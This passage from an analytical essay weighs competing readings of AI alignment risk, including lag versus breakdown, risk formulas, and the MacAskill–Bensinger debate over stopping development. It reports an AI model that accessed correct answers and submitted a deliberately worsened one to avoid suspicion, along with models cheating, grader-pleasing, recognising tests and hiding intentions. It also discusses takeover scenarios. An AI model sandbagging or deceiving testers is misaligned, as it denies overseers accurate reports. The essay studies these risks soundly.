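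Developers have also acted on what they found. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Gradualists expect roughly this sequence, in which a new model misbehaves and its developer notices before release and holds it back. Shah's view would also predict this case, since a minor update seems to have brought an unwelcome change in alignment. The case is less reassuring about models that pass their tests.

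Some repairs carry over to stronger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its results on safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

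This supports the lag reading and Clymer's hope that each generation of AIs can help align the next. But people already knew how to measure all ten failures. Pleasing the grader would be harder to repair this way, because an AI that does it competently gets the same score as an aligned one, so training has nothing to correct.

### No takeover-capable system has been tested

Soares and Yudkowsky can answer that none of this evidence comes from the situation that worries them. No developer has yet tested an AI capable of takeover, so the first critical try is still to come. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

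This answer predates the good results. Soares predicted in 2022 that AIs would do better on measures of alignment before the turn, and others who are pessimistic about the future are also fairly happy with present models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. Choosing whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human would be difficult for him, but he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about later models.

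If both sides expected weaker AIs to behave well, then seeing them do so shouldn't change anyone's view much. The same goes for bad behaviour. A defender of the sharp left turn who dismisses successful repairs because the models were too weak can't then cite the emergent misalignment experiments as evidence that a turn is coming. Collier objected to the book's use of Sydney for the same reason.

Recent AI systems also differ from those in Soares's OpenMind story, and the difference slightly favours the critics. OpenMind's systems passed all their tests until the turn, and their makers concluded that alignment was easy. Real models have cheated, broken promises and attacked strangers while still far too weak to take over, and few people who work with them think alignment is easy. The sudden-breakdown reading becomes less likely if the failures that matter appear early in milder forms.

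Defenders can reply that the failures people see are not a fair sample, because developers find clumsy misbehaviour and train it out, so what remains tends to be harder to find. Mythos Preview was a small early example. Højmark and colleagues report that the model gained access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worsened one because a perfect score might look suspicious. But Anthropic caught it, partly because the model wrote down what it was doing.

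### What would separate a lag from a breakdown

The failure rates of new models can't show whether an alignment method has stopped working, because developers change their methods when they change the model. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same method to successive generations of models, and compare each model with a copy without the method to see how much difference it made.

Suppose a method reduces some kind of misbehaviour from 20% to 2% in one model and from 30% to 3% in the next. The second model has a stronger tendency to misbehave, but the method still removes nine-tenths of the misbehaviour. If the method reduced the rate only from 30% to 28% in a third model, it would have broken down. In a lag, the old method would keep working on the problem it was designed for, but new models would bring new problems that took developers a few months or a model generation to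 fix.

It also helps to record how long each fix takes. If new problems took four months to fix, then three, then two, while capabilities grew at a steady rate, alignment would be catching up. If the delay stayed at four months while Anthropic and other companies doubled their pace of progress again, each fix would arrive after twice as much growth in capability, so the lag would continue and get worse.

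Chen and colleagues have already tested fixed methods on larger models. The most useful extension would be to test them on models that differ in kind as well as size, especially ones that keep learning after release, where Byrnes expects the trouble. An easier experiment would use the ARC-AGI-3 setups. Researchers could run the same model, with the same weights, in software that lets it solve a third of the games and in software that lets it solve nearly all of them, then compare its behavior on tasks that reward cheating. If it behaved just as well in both, a large and sudden gain in usable ability would have left its alignment intact.

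Any of these experiments could mislead if the models recognised them as tests. Researchers would therefore have to measure that suspicion, reduce it where they can, and separately analyse the runs where they find no sign of it. If a method worked for several generations and then failed in those runs just as a new ability appeared, that would be strong evidence for the breakdown reading. If the method kept working in those runs, even a committed pessimist should become less confident that alignment methods fail as capabilities grow, but could still doubt that they will hold once a model has a real chance to take over.

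## Which conclusions need the strong reading

Telling a lag from a breakdown would take tests on several generations of models, and companies and governments have to act before the results are in. How much they need to know first depends on what they want to conclude. People on the pessimistic side of this debate draw three conclusions: that catastrophe is nearly certain, that it is a serious risk, and that development should stop. Harms, replying to the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book, asks readers to separate the prediction in its title from the call to stop until researchers have better methods.

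Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are hard to compare when some assume that somebody builds a superintelligence and others don't. Bentham's Bulldog counts the chance that nobody ever builds one, perhaps because of a global ban, among his reasons for optimism. Harms answers that MIRI predicts doom only if somebody does. A good chance of a ban makes catastrophe less likely overall, but it isn't an argument against having the ban.

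### A serious risk

The lag reading is enough to conclude that catastrophe is a serious risk, provided there is a real chance that a takeover-capable AI arrives while alignment is still behind. The raised-requirement reading is also enough. Neither reading establishes how big the risk is, but it doesn't have to be very big to be serious. Bentham's Bulldog, who considers himself a rosy optimist, puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and he still calls the situation very dire and wants the world to do much more about it.

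People who disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is nearly certain often agree that the risk is serious. Carlsmith concluded in 2021 that there was at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and he raised the figure to more than 10% in his 2022 report on power-seeking AI. Soares, commenting on the earlier version, agreed with the conclusion but called 5% "much too low". In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris calls the first two parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best available explanation, for a general audience, of the basic case, although the book's thesis didn't persuade him.

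### Near-certainty from a single system

Let f be the chance that alignment falls short in a takeover-capable AI, and r the chance that people find and repair the shortfall in time. If every unrepaired shortfall ends in catastrophe, the risk is

f(1 − r)

The risk depends heavily on both f and r, and nobody has measured either. For illustration, the risk is about 93% if f = 0.95 and r = 0.02, but 15% if f = 0.5 and r = 0.7.

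The risk can't exceed either f or 1 − r, so a risk above 90% requires f above 0.9 and r below 0.1. The strong reading meets both conditions, because a nearly certain breakdown makes f high and its suddenness makes r low. A modest reading doesn't establish either one, because developers might still do the extra alignment work or wait for alignment to catch up.

But r can also be low because people are slow or careless. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% without mentioning a jump in capabilities. He lists things that have to go right in three areas. The world has to be in a state where a leading developer has enough time and a workable plan for using its AI. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. And the developer has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure,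 take warning signs seriously, and keep its technology from leaking.

If each of the three areas has a 40% chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is about 6% if they are independent and 40% if they succeed or fail together. Soares accepts that they are correlated and that humanity's chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the three probabilities. He adds that however many problems he lists, his estimate of that chance can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about how competent people will be. He doesn't think he is wrong, and cites the American government's response to COVID as an example of what to expect.

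So near-certainty doesn't strictly require a sudden breakdown, but without one it requires an equally extreme assumption. For Soares, that assumption is that humanity will handle AGI very badly. He says his argument would fail if people rapidly became much more competent about AGI than they seem to be about everything else. Experiments on how AIs generalize can't settle whether people will become that competent.

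The formula also leaves out the chance that a takeover fails. A commenter under Soares's post complained that Soares treated an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar. In the board game Go, he said, about a year passed between the first time an AI beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. Go has fixed rules and needs no factories or laboratories, so the comparison favors the AI. If an unrepaired shortfall led to a successful takeover only 80% of the time, the 93% above would fall to about 74%.

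### The same risk many times over

There probably won't be only one takeover-capable AI. Yudkowsky's 2022 list has five more developers reaching that point within about two years of the leader. Suppose each new system carries the milder risk of 15%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n systems is then

1 − 0.85ⁿ

which comes to about 56% for 5 systems, 80% for 10 and 96% for 20. Every system in this example has an even chance of being well aligned, and its developers repair most of the shortfalls that do occur. Near-certainty can therefore come from the lag or raised-requirement reading, with no breakdown of any kind.

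The result depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that developers learn nothing from one system to the next. If each system were a fifth less risky than the one before, the total risk would level off at about 54%, however many they built. If each were half as risky as the one before, it would level off at about 27%.

The other assumption is that the risks from different systems are independent. Systems built in similar ways will tend to share flaws and strengths. Perhaps alignment is either hard, with a 28% risk from each system, or fairly easy, with a 2% risk, and the two are equally likely. The first system still carries a 15% risk, but surviving it is some evidence that alignment is easy. In the extreme case, where one underlying fact decides whether all the systems are safe or all are deadly, the total risk stays at 15% for any number of systems.

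| Illustrative assumption | 1 system | 5 systems | 10 systems | 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no learning | 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| Each system a fifth less risky than the last | 15% | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Alignment either hard or fairly easy for all | 15% | 45% | 57% | 67% |

Small errors grow in the same way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many ways for a thing to happen can make it look almost inevitable. Lowering the risk per system from 15% to 5% lowers the total for 20 independent systems from 96% to 64%. Harms gives a similar example, even though he is pessimistic himself. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might decide that a 99% chance of surviving AI that year sounds reasonable. Doing this for every year of a century gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, and almost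 none of that estimate comes from knowledge about AI.

Repeated risk implies that everyone will probably die if people keep building these systems, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that building one is enough. The 96% figure therefore supports a different claim from the one in their title.

Even so, the calculation is a problem for anyone who finds 15% tolerable. To keep the total risk below 10% over 20 independent systems, each system's risk would have to be only about 0.5%. If alignment still fell short half the time, people would have to catch and fix 99% of those cases.

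### Splitting an argument into stages

Pessimists object that dividing an argument into stages, as these estimates do, tends to make its conclusion look too unlikely. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done four of the six. Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance of completing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

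Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in this kind of reasoning. First, people forget to estimate each stage's probability as if all the earlier stages had happened, or they adjust their estimate too little when they do. For example, a candidate who has won four times against expectations is probably stronger than he looked. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer moderate probabilities, so with enough stages they can make any outcome look improbable.

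The first mistake is easy to make with f(1 − r). If alignment has fallen short in an AI capable of takeover, it has done so despite everything its developers tried, and their tests may not detect the flaw. r should be the chance of a repair in that situation. Someone who thinks developers usually catch 70% of problems might have to lower r from 70% to 40%, which with f = 0.5 would double the risk from 15% to 30%.

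Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog makes all three mistakes. The 2.6% estimate comes from multiplying the chances that people build a superintelligence (90%), that ordinary training doesn't align it (30%), that better methods don't either (30%), that no near miss leads people to shut such AIs down (40%), and that the AI can defeat humanity (80%). Bentham's Bulldog says each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected, which should make him less confident in the better methods too. If he raised their chance of failure from 30% to 60%, his total would be 5.2%. Harms also mentions routes that aren't in the list, such as a single power-hungry AI holding humanity hostage while most others are aligned, or people gradually giving up control to keep pace.

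Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He wrote that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. He also described his figures as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false.

Still, someone can estimate in stages without making these mistakes. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes to success because one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see how well the method had worked in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy.

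How much the objection matters depends on whether there is only one route. Zvi Mowshowitz uses it in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought the book's takeover story multiplied one improbability by another. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story tries several plans at once and has backups, so one failed step doesn't save anyone. That is a good reply to Marcus's arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to f and r, because a takeover-capable AI that is well aligned, or that people repair in time, isn't looking for another way to take over.

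The objection can show that a low estimate should be higher, but it gives no reason to raise it as far as 93%. It also applies to Soares's list of things that must go right. Splitting survival into stages makes it look unlikely, so he has to rely on his judgement of human competence.

### MacAskill and Bensinger on how much risk is enough

In his review of the book, MacAskill rejects both its prediction and its remedy. He thinks the comparison with evolution misleads people about how hard alignment is, because natural selection wasn't trying to make humans care about their genes in new environments, whereas developers are trying to make AIs behave well in them. He also distinguishes imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. He suggests that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might dislike risk and accept a deal with people instead of gambling on a takeover. Bensinger answers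 that taking control may be the safer choice for such an AI, since people who stayed in charge could build another AI that threatened it.

MacAskill considers the proposed global ban extremely unlikely to happen. He says that if governments implemented it badly, developers who were behind could catch up, and there might be more competitors when work resumed. He also thinks the proposal distracts from more practical measures.

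Bensinger read this as a call for governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. For that to end well, he argued, alignment must be easy enough for researchers to solve with help from weaker AIs, they must have enough time, the careful companies must make no serious mistakes, the careless ones must be competent or restrained, and whoever ends up with the power must use it wisely. He found it hard to be more than 90% confident that all these conditions would hold. On that view, racing ahead has at least a 10% chance of ruining the world, a level of risk nobody would accept for a plane their family was boarding.

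MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He thought the chance of an AI takeover was high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and had elsewhere put his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He favoured an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI development at the critical time. He readily said that the option to slow down would be extremely valuable. But he said that neither the book's argument nor his objection to it was about a 10% chance of ruin. He asked how anyone could be so confident that present work, if it is merely insufficient, as MIRI says, will stay insufficient even with extra time and help from near-human AIs.

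Another participant asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. This is a fair question to ask someone who wants to build a superintelligence, since they are imposing the risk. But it doesn't show that catastrophe is nearly certain, because someone can be unsure whether the work will suffice and still put the risk at 15%.

Bensinger's point about the plane has the same limits. It would not defend the book's thesis, because it replaces "everyone will almost certainly die" with "there is an unacceptable chance that everyone will die". This weaker conclusion follows from weaker premises and needs no new premise about how AIs generalize. Many of the book's critics accept it, and Collier had already said she would agree with a book that claimed only this.

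But Bensinger also gives separate arguments for the stronger conclusion in the same reply. He argues that people and weaker AIs would make almost no progress on alignment if companies raced ahead, and he compares gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. These arguments may be bad, but because he makes them, he isn't equivocating.

In a later conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident about MacAskill's views. He also said that MIRI cared far less about whether the risk was 20% to 50% or much higher than about whether people agreed that the situation was crazy and that governments should get involved. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to put the much stronger claim at the centre of their book, so reviewers could reasonably respond to it. Bensinger accepted this.

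MacAskill's reply is also incomplete. He is right about what the book argues, but a risk in the upper part of his range would be enough for many people to want development to stop. Mowshowitz makes this point about Marcus, who doubts that a superintelligence would be sure to win a conflict with humanity. Mowshowitz thinks a large chance that it would win is already sufficient reason not to build it. He also says that if he believed one reviewer's risk estimate of 10% to 20%, he would favour not building a superintelligence for a while, provided there was a way to do it.

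The real disagreement between MacAskill and MIRI is over that proviso. The case for stopping needs only a serious risk, plus reasons to think that stopping is possible and would do more good than the alternatives. The claim that nothing short of stopping will help needs much more, and even near-certain disaster wouldn't establish it. Suppose five partial measures each remove a fifth of whatever risk remains. Together they would reduce a 15% risk to about 5%, and a 93% risk to about 30%. The second reduction is much larger, so a pessimist who thought the measures worked should be even keener on them than MacAskill is. To dismiss them, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that such measures barely work.

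### From readings to policy

The readings also recommend different things to governments and companies, including different times to act.

| Reading | Policy it favours |
|---|---|
| Lag | Slow down or pause until alignment catches up |
| Asymmetry | Pay for separate alignment research, since a pause without it gains little |
| Raised requirement | Limit what AIs can reach and do until their alignment meets a higher standard |
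| Breakdown | Test old methods again on each new kind of AI, and be ready to halt if they fail |
| Sudden breakdown | Stop before the transition starts, because there will be no time to stop during it |
| Strong reading | Ban development until researchers have very different methods |

On the milder readings, a government could let development continue and prepare to halt it if the evidence got worse. MacAskill's wish for an option to slow down fits this approach. On the sudden-breakdown reading, the evidence would come too late to use. So the dispute about speed matters more to whether people can wait for a warning before stopping than to whether they should ever stop.

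Waiting also requires deciding in advance what would count as a warning. Bensinger asks those who hope AIs will solve alignment what result would convince them the plan was failing, how early they would see it, and how much time governments would then have. Anyone who relies on a milder reading to justify carrying on should be able to answer these questions. Answering them would be even harder if the AIs were hiding their intentions.

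Acting on the wrong reading does harm in either direction. MacAskill describes a conversation with someone who took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety, but wasn't interested because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. A ban that covered only some developers could also increase other dangers. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that some risks are reasons to restrict access to the best models to governments or trusted parties, while the risk that a few people gain too much power is a reason to spread access widely. Reducing the number of developers would lower the repeated risk from many independent systems, but it would leave more power with those still allowed to build them.
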